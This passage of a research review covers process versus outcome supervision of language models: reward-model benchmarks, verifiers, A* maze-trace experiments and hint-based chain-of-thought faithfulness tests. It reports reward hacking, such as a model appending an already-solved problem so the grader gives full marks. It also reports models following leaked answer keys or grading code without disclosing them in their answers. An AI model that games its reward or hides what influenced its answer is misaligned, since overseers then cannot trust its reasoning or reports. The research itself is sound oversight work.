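| Monte Carlo, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model as judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The version trained on human labels was the best at finding mistakes, although these labels were fewer and covered only MATH problems. The version trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels came first on best-of-8 selection, but the differences were small, and none of the four versions beat a majority vote, which got 66.2%. The versions differed much more on ProcessBench, and the best-of-8 scores did not reveal those differences.

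The Monte Carlo labels failed on hard problems, as one would expect. On grade-school problems, which the model could usually finish, the PRM trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels scored 74.0, while the PRM trained on human labels scored 68.2. On Omni-MATH, the hardest set, the Monte Carlo PRM scored 19.8, compared with 44.3 for the PRM trained on human labels. The Monte Carlo PRM also flagged errors in 46% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions, which is consistent with sound steps in hard problems getting bad labels. But the PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s data made the opposite mistake and passed nearly everything, so the direction of the error must depend on more than the labeling method.

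Zhang and colleagues also tested whether PRMs could locate the mistake in the 259 Omni-MATH solutions that had the right answer but a wrong step. The PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s data located it in 1.2% of them. The PRM trained on PRM800K located it in only 28.2%, perhaps partly because its training data had so few solutions of this kind. Best-of-8 selection does not reveal this weakness, because choosing a badly reasoned solution with the right answer does not lower a PRM's score. A PRM that rejected such solutions might even score worse.

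In four published PRMs, the lowest step score fell on the last step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tuning PRMs for best-of-N selection (choosing the highest-scoring of N solutions) has shifted them from scoring steps to scoring answers. They may be right, but the labels could produce the same pattern without any tuning. At least three of the four PRMs were trained on labels derived from final answers. If a model can still recover from an early mistake, its estimated chance of success will not reach its lowest point until it writes the wrong answer.

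For the same reason, multiplying Monte Carlo scores makes little sense. If a solution has a 0.75 chance of success after each of four steps, the product is 0.32, although the chance after the last step is still 0.75. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score alone worked better for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product or minimum worked better for those trained on judgements of the steps themselves.

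Their remedy was to keep a training solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and a language-model judge agreed on where the first mistake was, which discarded about 60% of the data. The final PRMs, trained on the remaining data, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. Despite a large improvement, the larger one still located the mistake in only 64.5% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions.

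A language model may judge steps more accurately when it hasn't seen the correct answer. In *ScalePRM* (2025), Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues had a model check each solution 16 times without seeing the correct answer, and took a majority vote on every step. A PRM trained on these labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 66.4 for one trained on labels from a judge that had seen the answer. The researchers say that the judge that had seen the answer tended to pass flawed steps when the solution's final answer was right and fault sound steps when it was wrong. The difference in scores is small, but this explanation agrees with what Sun and colleagues found about graders. It also raises a doubt about PRM800K, whose labellers knew the answers too.

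### How many more outcome labels would it take?

A step label contains more information than an outcome label, but outcome labels are easier to collect. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, enough outcome labels make up for the difference. In their setting, a model makes *H* choices in a row, each choice earns a reward, and the learner sees only the total reward.

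Shop receipts that show only the total are a useful comparison. From enough receipts with overlapping purchases, a person could work out the price of each item. The method in the proof similarly looks for step rewards that add up to the observed totals. A learner can then use these to predict how well a new policy, meaning a new way of choosing steps, would perform. Up to a constant, the error in that prediction is at most

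*H*^(3/2) × √(*C* × log(*K*/δ) / *n*)

where *n* is the number of recorded attempts, *K* is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. *C* measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy makes some choice in some situation and how often the recorded attempts do.

The number of attempts needed therefore grows as a power of *H* rather than exponentially, provided *C* stays moderate. It can still be large, since by this bound doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many attempts for the same accuracy. The proof also assumes that the learner works from attempts recorded in advance, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that the total is the sum of the step rewards.

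Language models fit these conditions badly. The "situation" a model faces is the whole text so far, so two different solutions soon diverge and share no situations after that. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge that when each choice is a token, coverage of situations reduces to coverage of entire solutions. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of 20 choices in some solution, *C* is at least 2²⁰, or about a million. The theorem therefore guarantees little here, but this does not show that step labels would do better, because guarantees for process supervision usually contain the same *C*.

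The assumption about totals matters more for an overseer. A final-answer check gives full marks to a solution that contains a trace error but reaches the correct answer. That reward is still a sum of step rewards, with all of it assigned to the last step, but recovering the step rewards would not show whether the earlier steps were valid. The theorem is about learning to earn the reward, so an overseer who wants sound reasoning needs a reward that depends on it.

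Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reached a much more pessimistic result by assuming that the information the outcome carries about a step shrinks by a factor η with every later step. With η = 0.85, judging a step 20 places from the end takes about 26 times as many samples as judging one at the end, and a step 100 places from the end takes about 11 million times as many. Emadi argues that his result is compatible with the theorem of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie because *C* grows exponentially in his setting. *The Deterministic Horizon*, a 2026 thesis, derives an intermediate ratio of *n*/ln *n* for a chain of *n* steps, so process supervision needs about 6.7 times fewer examples for 20 steps and 21.7 times fewer for 100.

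These results disagree because they rest on different assumptions about how steps affect outcomes. They also describe learners that must find out from the labels which steps are good. A language model already trained on a lot of mathematics has an advantage in identifying good steps. The 2022 ORM's scores, for example, matched step labels more closely than they matched the outcome labels it was trained on.

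### A verifier rewarded only for its verdict

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately used this prior knowledge. They trained a verifier, a language model that reads someone else's solution, writes out its reasoning, marks each step as valid or invalid, and then predicts whether the solution is correct. In training, it received a reward of 1 if that prediction was right and 0 otherwise, with no reward for its step marks. But if checking the steps helps it reach the right verdict, training will reinforce careful checking too.

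It worked well on mathematics. With outcome labels on only 3,200 solutions, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench. It scored higher than every trained PRM in the comparison. It also beat GPT-5.4-Instruct (79.4) and Claude-4.7-Opus (79.3), which had no special training for the task, but not OpenAI's older o1-mini (87.9). The improvement seems to have depended on the written thoughts. In a related model, one pass through the training data raised the ProcessBench score by 13.9 points when the model wrote its thoughts first, but by only 0.7 when it went straight to the labels.

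Fan and colleagues support the result with a lower bound on how much the verifier's thoughts reveal about which steps are correct:

information about the steps ≥ H(*D*|*R*) − H(error) − H(*D*|*Y*,*R*)

*D* is whether the solution is correct, *R* is the network's internal representation of the problem and solution before it writes anything, and *Y* is the list of true step labels. The first term is the uncertainty about *D* before any thoughts are written. The second is the binary entropy of the verifier's error rate, and the third is the uncertainty about *D* that would remain if the step labels were known. If the first term is 0.9 bits, the verifier is wrong 5% of the time (0.29 bits), and the third term is 0.1 bits, then the thoughts must contain at least 0.51 bits about the steps.

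That guarantee is weak because *D* has only two values, so the bound can never exceed 1 bit. Locating the first mistake among ten equally likely steps takes 3.3 bits. A thought could satisfy the bound by revealing only that there was a mistake somewhere. The evidence that these verifiers learn to locate mistakes comes instead from the ProcessBench scores.

The bound is more useful for predicting failure. It falls to zero if the network can guess the verdict without writing, or if the step labels do not determine whether the solution succeeds. Fan and colleagues saw signs of both problems. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its verdicts improved quickly, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. They think it had learned to predict wrong answers without properly checking the steps. A version of the model first trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved on both measures.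 On tasks such as searching for information or using software tools, the average gains were only 2.5 to 5.4 points. An attempt at such a task can fail because the model never took a necessary action, in which case there may be no wrong step to find.

### Rewards for reasoning models

These verifiers score solutions written by another model, the generator. Using a reward model to train the generator is riskier, because reinforcement learning makes the generator more likely to produce whatever scores well, including text that exploits the reward model's mistakes.

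DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for checkable outcomes because it had found that both outcome and process reward models, when trained, were open to such exploitation. A program that compares an answer with a known one has far fewer mistakes to exploit. *VeriGate* (2026) gives the same reason for the popularity of outcome rewards, and warns that PRMs can be biased or badly calibrated because they are learned models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says OpenAI's reasoning models are believed to use PRMs also, but this is an inference from OpenAI's published research, and the company has not disclosed its method.

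Rahman and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a PRM, and the model learned to exploit the reward in several ways. It learned to end its answers with an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The PRM graded that problem instead and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real problems fell to almost zero. When part of the reward was the share of correct steps, the model split simple operations into many trivial steps. When the reward was instead divided by the number of steps, the model put its whole solution into one step.

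Monte Carlo scores have a related flaw. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie proved that rewarding a model for its chance of success after each step can lead to a worse policy than rewarding the outcome. If a solution has a 0.75 chance of success, a restatement that leaves the chance unchanged could earn another 0.75. Rewarding the *change* in that chance avoids this, since the restatement would earn nothing.

Rahman and colleagues got better results from their PRM than from checking answers after they added rules against the exploits they had found. Average accuracy on six sets of competition and other mathematics problems was 47.4% with the PRM and 43.9% with outcome rewards. The gap is less impressive than it looks, because the PRM's lead on each of the two 30-question AIME sets was one question. The PRM wrote an assessment of every step, but the model's reward was only the PRM's final yes or no on the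 whole solution.

Two comparisons from 2026 also favour giving some reward for steps, at least in small or artificial settings. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* found that rewarding only outcomes made a model worse at abductive reasoning (working back from observations to an explanation) than it was before reinforcement learning. Basing 20% of the reward on how well the trace matched a reference prevented this.

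Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a small model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. A "process-only" reward, based on the share of the model's steps that matched the reference calculations, led to 63.7% accuracy, compared with 53.8% for rewarding only the final answer. A mixture with 90% of the weight on steps reached 61.1%, but one with 10% on steps reached only 49.3%, worse than rewarding the final answer alone. The process-only reward still partly depended on the outcome, because the last reference calculation usually gives the answer.

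Palandye and colleagues' figures contradict the claim in their summary that process rewards also made the reasoning more valid. On the 45 questions they examined more closely, 22% of the process-only model's traces were logically well formed, compared with 40% of the outcome-only model's. The process-only model wrote long solutions that often repeated or contradicted themselves. Its reward counted matching calculations, whether or not they formed a coherent argument. The mixed reward with 90% of its weight on steps did best, at 60%, though 45 questions are too few to settle which reward produces the soundest reasoning.

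## Maze solving: correct paths with invalid written searches

People or language models have to check the steps of a mathematical solution, and both make mistakes. In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training small models on a task where an ordinary program can check every written step. The models learned to find paths through mazes from written records of A*, a standard search algorithm.

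### How A* searches a maze

A* keeps an "open list" of cells it could explore next. It scores each cell by adding *g*, the number of moves from the start, to *h*, an estimate of the moves left. In these mazes, *h* was the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. At each step, A* takes the cell with the lowest total, moves it to a "closed list" of finished cells and adds its free neighbours to the open list. Once the goal is on the closed list, A* follows the path back to the start.

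Take an invented 3×3 maze with the start at (0,0), the goal at (2,0), and walls at (1,0), (1,2) and (2,2). After A* closes the start, the record continues:

```
create 0 1 c1 c3
close 0 1 c1 c3
create 0 2 c2 c4
create 1 1 c2 c2
close 1 1 c2 c2
create 2 1 c3 c1
close 2 1 c3 c1
create 2 0 c4 c0
close 2 0 c4 c0
```

"Create" puts a cell on the open list and "close" moves it to the closed list. The first two numbers give the cell's position, and the numbers after each "c" are *g* and *h*. After the fourth line, *g* + *h* is 6 for cell (0,2) and 4 for cell (1,1), so A* closes (1,1). Closing (0,2) at this point would break the rules, as would creating the wall cell (1,0).

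*Beyond A** (2024) had already found that models trained on written search records, with a tenth as many training examples, solved new problems optimally more often than a larger model trained only on answers. Earlier work had measured only the models' answers, not whether the records the models wrote were valid.

### Training and testing

Stechly and colleagues trained a model with the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, but with a vocabulary of only 944 tokens and about 380 million parameters. The parameters started from random values, with no earlier training on other data. The training set had 50,000 mazes of 30×30 cells, each followed by the record of an A* search and the correct path. The mazes were generated with Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops.

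They then tested the model on 1,000 mazes of each of five kinds. The Wilson mazes were new, but the model had trained on others of that kind. Kruskal and depth-first mazes also have no loops, but their dead ends and corridors differ from those in Wilson mazes. Drunkard's-walk mazes have open, cave-like chambers, and Searchformer-style mazes have randomly scattered walls.

A path was correct if every move led to a neighbouring free cell and the last move reached the goal. A program checked each record by replaying it on its own open and closed lists, and rejected the record if any entry was malformed or broke the rules.

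| Test mazes | Correct paths, trained on paths only | Correct paths, trained on true records | Share of those with a valid record | Correct paths, trained on swapped records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 4.0% | 50.1% | 95.2% | 51.6% |
| Kruskal | 2.1% | 49.7% | 96.2% | 51.9% |
| Depth-first | 2.8% | 30.8% | 82.1% | 41.7% |
| Drunkard's walk | 0.0% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 26.0% |
| Searchformer-style | 0.0% | 0.0% | – | 0.2% |

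When the model trained on true records gave a correct path, the record before it was invalid about one time in 20 on Wilson mazes and more than one time in six on depth-first mazes. The model solved only 25 of the drunkard's-walk mazes, and only one of those solutions had a valid record. The model also sometimes gave a wrong path after a valid record.

The connection between valid records and correct paths is stronger than "loose", the word Stechly and colleagues use for it. The 2026 journal version of their paper adds models trained on 500,000 mazes. For one model, trained on Searchformer-style mazes, their figures imply that a record that followed the rules led to a correct path at least 83% of the time, while a record that broke them did so at most 11% of the time. A second run seems to show far fewer valid records, but those figures may be shares of all mazes rather than of correct paths.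 The standard for validity is also strict, since a single malformed entry makes a whole record invalid. About half of this model's faulty responses failed because of such an entry.

### Records from the wrong maze

A strong correlation doesn't show that the model needs valid records, so Stechly and colleagues tested this by shuffling the records among the training mazes. Each example then had a maze, a record of a search through a different maze, and the correct path through the first maze. A model trained on this data wrote tidy records that were never valid for the maze it was given. It still did slightly better than the original model on Wilson mazes and about ten times as well on drunkard's-walk mazes (last column of the table).

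The journal version repeated the comparison with models trained on Searchformer-style mazes. Models trained with swapped records scored higher than those trained with true ones on all five kinds of maze, in both runs, which used different random starting values. On new Searchformer-style mazes, the scores were 89.1% with swapped records and 56.2% with true ones in the first run, and 86.8% and 64.9% in the second. Shuffling the records differently gave similar results.

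They also trained models on mixtures of true and swapped records, then applied reinforcement learning with the group-based method that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The reward depended only on the path. This outcome supervision made the models much more accurate on Wilson mazes but did not reliably make their records more valid. When three-quarters of the training records were swapped, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 91.2%, while the share of correct paths with a valid record fell from 30.3% to 13.2%. When a quarter were swapped, accuracy rose from 64.7% to 82.5% and that share rose from 84.9% to 91.9%.

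### Do the words mean what they seem to mean?

Stechly and colleagues conclude that a trace can help a model without carrying the meaning that a reader finds in it. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to large reasoning models. DeepSeek had highlighted a moment when its model wrote "aha" mid-solution, as if it had suddenly understood something. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the word shows only that the model added another token to its text. They allow that traces may have a readable meaning, but argue that this meaning may be an accident of training on text that people wrote, so people should check the solution instead of trusting the trace. They cite their own study, in which seeing a trace made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

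Why would meaningless text help at all? Kambhampati and colleagues speculate that for a task *T* there is some additional text, *PA* (for "prompt augmentation"), that makes the model more likely to solve it:

P(solves *T* | *T* + *PA*) > P(solves *T* | *T*)

On this view, training teaches the model to write such text for itself. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati compares this to mumbling words to jog one's memory. But the inequality would also hold if *PA* were a list of correct intermediate results, so it doesn't favor his explanation over the ordinary one.

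One reply is that text can be wrong or meaningless to a reader and still store information the model uses, like the shifted Catalan numbers that Levy and colleagues describe. They therefore distinguish reasoning *tokens*, which the model uses, from reasoning *text*, which is how people interpret those tokens. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) offers some evidence for this, since removing everything except numbers and symbols from arithmetic traces made little difference to accuracy. This suggests that the stored results mattered more than the sentences around them.

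This reply is a good explanation of how a model could use a partly faulty record, but a poor one of the results with swapped records. In the swapped training data, the record was unrelated to the maze, so imitating it could not teach the model to store facts about the maze in the text, even in encoded form. The benefit probably had another source, perhaps the extra passes through the network, each of which processes the maze again.

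### Larger models and other tasks

Irrelevant records may help only small models trained from scratch. In an appendix to the journal version, Stechly and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, on A* records written as English sentences.

| Qwen3-8B trained on | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 99.7% | 98.5% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
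| True records | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| Swapped records | 98.0% | 98.2% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

Qwen3-8B solved 1.3% of Wilson mazes before training and 98.0% after training on swapped records, which Stechly and colleagues take as preliminary evidence that their findings generalise. But training on paths alone did better than training on swapped records for four of the five kinds of maze, so the swapped records seem to have added nothing. True records raised accuracy on depth-first mazes by 21 points, and every correct path on those mazes came with a valid record. Stechly and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have learned to solve mazes before they trained it.

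Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), another group that includes Kambhampati, found a similar pattern in arithmetic. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* used artificial grade-school problems for which a program can determine exactly which quantities each step should use. The group trained small models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. When all the training solutions were valid, 0.5% of correct answers to 15-operation problems had an invalid trace, compared with 31.6% for 23-operation problems.

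Just over half of those invalid traces on the longest problems had no arithmetic or formatting errors, and failed only because they did not fit the problem. In nearly all of these, the model used the wrong quantity, but this did not affect the answer, either because the quantity happened to have the right value or because a later multiplication by zero wiped out the mistake. The arithmetic in these problems keeps only remainders after division by 23, which makes such coincidences common.

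Swapped solutions did not help in this experiment:

| Training solutions | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 58.0% |
| None (answer only) | 87.6% | 24.7% | 17.7% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 17.4% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 27.8% |

The high scores in the first column come mostly from short problems, which the models could solve without useful working. On the longest problems, swapped solutions did little better than always answering zero, which would score about 15%. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that longer problems need more steps in sequence, while the unfamiliar mazes only had a different layout on the same grid.

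Scrambled solutions were much more useful, although none of the traces the model learned to write from them passed the checker. The scrambled part still contained the right names and values, and the other sentences were intact. So text that was partly nonsense to a reader could help, but only if it was about the right problem.

Experiments on ordinary pretrained models are harder to interpret because a solution with a wrong answer can still contain many correct steps. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) found that training on 25,778 mathematical solutions with wrong answers produced most of the improvement that came from training on 22,222 with right ones. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found a similar result in models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and gave the correct steps in those solutions as one reason. When its researchers deliberately introduced more errors, accuracy fell steadily.

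Nobody has run the maze experiment on a leading model. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed agreed that failures of smaller models may not carry over to the newest ones. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that his company's model reasons as a person would, and that anyone could read the chain of thought behind its solution to a famous geometry problem. But OpenAI had released only a summary that two experts rewrote with another model's help, so outsiders could not check the original steps.

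### Copying steps and following a procedure

Training a model to imitate correct steps is a form of process supervision, and Uesato and colleagues used it on grade-school problems. The maze models show that this training does not by itself make a model carry out the procedure those steps describe. A* works on any maze, but the model trained on Wilson mazes solved only five of 100 grids with no walls between the start and the goal, where A* would need very little search. The model often kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

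The length of a record was also misleading. The rank correlation between the length of the model's records and the length of A*'s searches was 0.98 on Wilson mazes (1 means that the two orderings match exactly), but 0.02 on Searchformer-style mazes. An overseer who had seen only Wilson mazes might have concluded that the model did more work on harder problems.

*Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) suggests one way imitation can go wrong. When a search reaches a dead end, the decision to turn back should depend only on the current state. Models trained on full search records also learned to rely on the history, and often made different decisions in the same state when the histories differed. Preventing the network from using earlier parts of the record fixed this without changing the training data.

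A model can also copy good habits without the understanding they suggest. Puduppully and colleagues' model left unnecessary steps out of its solutions, and earlier researchers had taken this kind of brevity as a sign of planning. But every training problem asked for the last quantity in a chain of calculations. When Puduppully and colleagues asked about an earlier quantity instead, up to 9.7% of the model's correct solutions included unnecessary steps, most of which led towards the original question. The model adapted to the new question in at least 90% of its correct solutions, so habit is only part of the explanation.

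None of these experiments rewarded a model for writing valid steps. The A* checker could have provided that reward without human labels, and training with it might well have produced more valid records. But rewarding valid records would not guarantee that the model used them. In about 7% of responses from the model trained on true Searchformer-style records, the record followed the rules of A* but the model's path did not match it.

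## Planted hints: influences the written reasoning leaves out

In the maze experiments, a program could check every entry in a trace because the rules of A* fixed what each entry should be. No such rules exist for questions about medicine or law, and nobody knows everything that affects a model's answers to them. But researchers can add an influence themselves, such as a hint in the prompt. If the hint changes the answer, they know one thing that affected it and can check whether the trace mentions it.

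### Asking the same question twice

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. He first asked each model 498 multiple-choice questions: 300 from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. He then repeated every question with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. A case counted only if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times with the five text-based kinds of hint. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning trace in each of these cases acknowledged the hint. The disclosure rate is the share of traces that did.

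The test examines whether a trace is complete, in the everyday sense that it names what influenced the answer. It ignores whether the steps are valid, so a trace can argue for D with true or false statements and get the same mark. Jia, Benton and Easley's formal measure is less demanding about completeness, because a trace that argues for D and concludes D can meet it even if the model argued for D only because of the hint.

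Models do not always give the same answer twice, so some switches to the hinted option would have happened without the hint. Young's definition of an influenced answer counts these switches too. They hardly matter for a hint that changes half the answers, but one of his hints, a claim that the model had picked the option in an earlier conversation, changed only 650 of about 6,000. If asking again without a hint would have moved 2% of answers to the hinted option, about 120 of those 650 switches had nothing to do with the hint, and the model had no influence to disclose in those traces. *CRoS* (2026) reduces the problem by using only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, and by making them open-ended so that it can't reach the hinted answer by picking at random.

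### The first results, and the effect of rewarding answers

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They biased their prompts, for instance by ordering the answers in the worked examples to follow a positional pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their explanations did not mention it. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes the design as a comparison of similar cases that differed in the biasing feature. Since none of the traces mentioned that feature, the comparison held the trace roughly constant while the answer changed, although Turpin and colleagues did not fix the trace's text. This counts against the simple picture in which the prompt affects the answer only through the trace.

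Their models had no special training in reasoning. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a similar test with six kinds of hint on two models that had such training. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where a hint changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

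Chen and colleagues also tested whether outcome-based reinforcement learning would make a model disclose more. Disclosure improved, but Young calls the gains "modest and plateauing", and Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, places the plateau early in training. Some improvement might be expected, since a model that relies more on its trace might be expected to write down more of what it is using. The limited gains are not very surprising, because a reward for the final answer is the same whether or not the trace mentions the hint. When reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

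### What counts as a mention

Young's 2026 figures are much higher than Anthropic's. They also vary a lot with the kind of hint and with the method of judging traces:

| Hint | Answers switched | Disclosed, by a language-model judge | Disclosed, by keywords and a panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
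| The answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared two methods of checking reasoning traces for the influence of a hint. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the model relied on the hint to reach its answer. The second passed any trace with a phrase such as "the professor suggested" and sent only the remaining traces to a panel of three models. When the hint was a professor's opinion, 883 traces passed the second method but failed the first, and only 2 did the reverse. A trace would pass the second and fail the first if the model noted the professor's view, said it would check independently, and then argued its way to the professor's answer.

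The right standard depends on what the overseer wants to know. A mention is enough to warn an overseer that a hint was present, and by that standard the professor's opinion was nearly always disclosed. An overseer who wants to know why the model answered D needs a trace that states that the hint mattered. Young's methods disagree largely because they measure these two different things, so he goes too far in concluding that faithfulness is not an objective, measurable property of a model. But the choice of method does change which models look best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 by keywords and panel, and seventh by the judge.

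*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* describes an attempt by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to reproduce the Anthropic results using the original wording of the hints. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, R1 again acknowledged using the hints far more than 39% of the time. When the much older Claude 3 Opus judged the same transcripts, the rate came close to Anthropic's figure, so for now the 39% is probably best read as one judge's estimate. R1 also followed wrong hints far less often than Chen and colleagues had reported, which Redwood could not explain. An automated system did much of the work under human direction, and the person who wrote it up was about 85% confident in the basic conclusions.

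The two judges disagreed about one transcript, which shows how hard the judgement can be. The question described a mentally competent 87-year-old patient who was refusing insulin and knew she would die without it. The prompt included grading code that accepted only option B, seeking a court-appointed guardian. R1's reasoning repeatedly favoured option C, respecting her refusal, and several times noted what the code accepted. At one point it reads "since the internal function says 'B', I'll go with that", but it ends by choosing C. R1 then answered B without mentioning the code, arguing that the patient's isolation made an independent assessment prudent. Opus 4.8 counted the transcript as disclosure because R1 had preferred C before it turned to the code, while Claude 3 Opus did not, because R1 had argued against relying on the code.

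A person who saw only R1's final argument would have had no reason to suspect the hint. Final answers often omit such influences. Using a cruder keyword search, Young found words referring to the hint in about 87.5% of his models' reasoning traces but in only 28.6% of their answers to the user. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgment, but it may also be missing because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning.

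### Newer models and correct hints

In the Redwood rerun, all thirty models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, still followed hints to some extent. This contradicts some of Anthropic's reports on its newer models, which said that hint tests had stopped working because those models rarely used the hints. The newer Claude models did follow hints less than the older ones Anthropic had tested. The GPT-5.6 models were among the most likely to follow a wrong hint and seldom mentioned doing so. For these and the other newest models, however, the judge could read only a summary of the reasoning, so some of the omissions may come from the summary.

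All thirty models disclosed correct hints less often than incorrect ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap is an artefact, because models saw a correct hint only on questions they had first got wrong, and they may have solved the problem themselves on the second attempt. When the researchers dropped every question that a model got right at least once in five attempts without a hint, about 41% of the total, the median gap fell to 19 points. On the full set, the median gap was 21 points if any mention of the hint counted as disclosure.

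If the remaining gap is real, it is a problem for both kinds of supervision. A model that copies a correct answer from a leaked key passes any check of its final answer, and it is less likely to mention the key in its trace than if the key were wrong. The correct-hint results rest on small samples, in some cases as few as 11 questions. But Young cites an earlier experiment by Cornish and Rogers that found a larger gap on 445 logic puzzles, where R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

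### Influences that arrive through a tool

A hint in the question itself is easy to notice, but models that work as agents also get information from emails, notes and web pages. This information arrives in tool returns, the text a program returns when the model looks something up. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters where a hint appears. They asked models questions without a right answer, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and included evidence of what the user would prefer to hear. The same words appeared either in the user's message or in a tool return. The evidence was either a plain summary of the user's leanings or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer them.

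Their standard is stricter than a mention. The trace has to state a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. From the share of answers that follow the preference and the share of those whose traces state such a decision, they calculate

unverbalized adoption = following rate × (1 − stated rate)

If half the answers follow the preference and this is stated in 60% of their traces, the rate of unverbalized adoption is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so a reader of the traces would miss the tailoring in one case out of five.

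All 15 models stated the decision less often when the preference came through a tool than when it came in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All of them also stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference. Since each question had only two sides, some answers must have matched the preference by coincidence, and in those cases the model had no decision to state. Gema and colleagues limited this problem by counting only cases in which the model took no firm position without the evidence. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between the user's message and the tool by no more than 7 points.

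They also had two other models try to detect the tailoring, with and without the trace. The stronger monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, did detectably better with the trace only when the preference was in the user's message.

### Does an omission make a trace unfaithful?

The 2025 version of Barez and colleagues' *CoT Is Not Explainability* draws on results like these and calls unfaithfulness "a systematic phenomenon". In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the hint test cannot support that conclusion. A network's computation is spread over many parts that work at once, so any account of it in sentences must leave things out. A trace that omits the hint may therefore be an incomplete report of the reasoning rather than a false one. The hint may also shape the reasoning steps without appearing in the trace.

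The usual result held for three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, whose reasoning traces left out the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it had changed their answer. Yet many of the same traces, more than half for some models, counted as faithful under other tests, which delete the trace or make the model unlearn a step. Those tests check whether the answer depends on the trace, so they can't show that the trace gives the right reasons for the answer.

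Their second piece of evidence comes from sampling. They generated 128 traces for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* traces mentioned the hint. With the professor's opinion, this reached nearly 0.9 for one model at *k* = 16, though it stayed below 0.5 for the other two. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase as a sign that the omissions were due to limited space. But more samples do not make any single trace longer, and the chance of at least one mention has to increase with *k* if the model ever mentions the hint at all. For a model that does so in a share *p* of its traces, it is

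1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If *p* is 0.13, this gives 0.89 for 16 traces, although 87% of the traces still leave the hint out.

With hints in metadata or marked by black squares, the curves for the small models stayed nearly flat. Zaman and Srivastava think this counts against chance as an explanation, because random mentions would have produced similar growth for every hint. But the growth would differ if the model mentioned some hints less often than others. A model that mentions a hint once in a thousand traces has only a 1.6% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 traces. The flat curves fit a model that hardly ever mentions those hints, which is the finding that the objection was meant to explain away.

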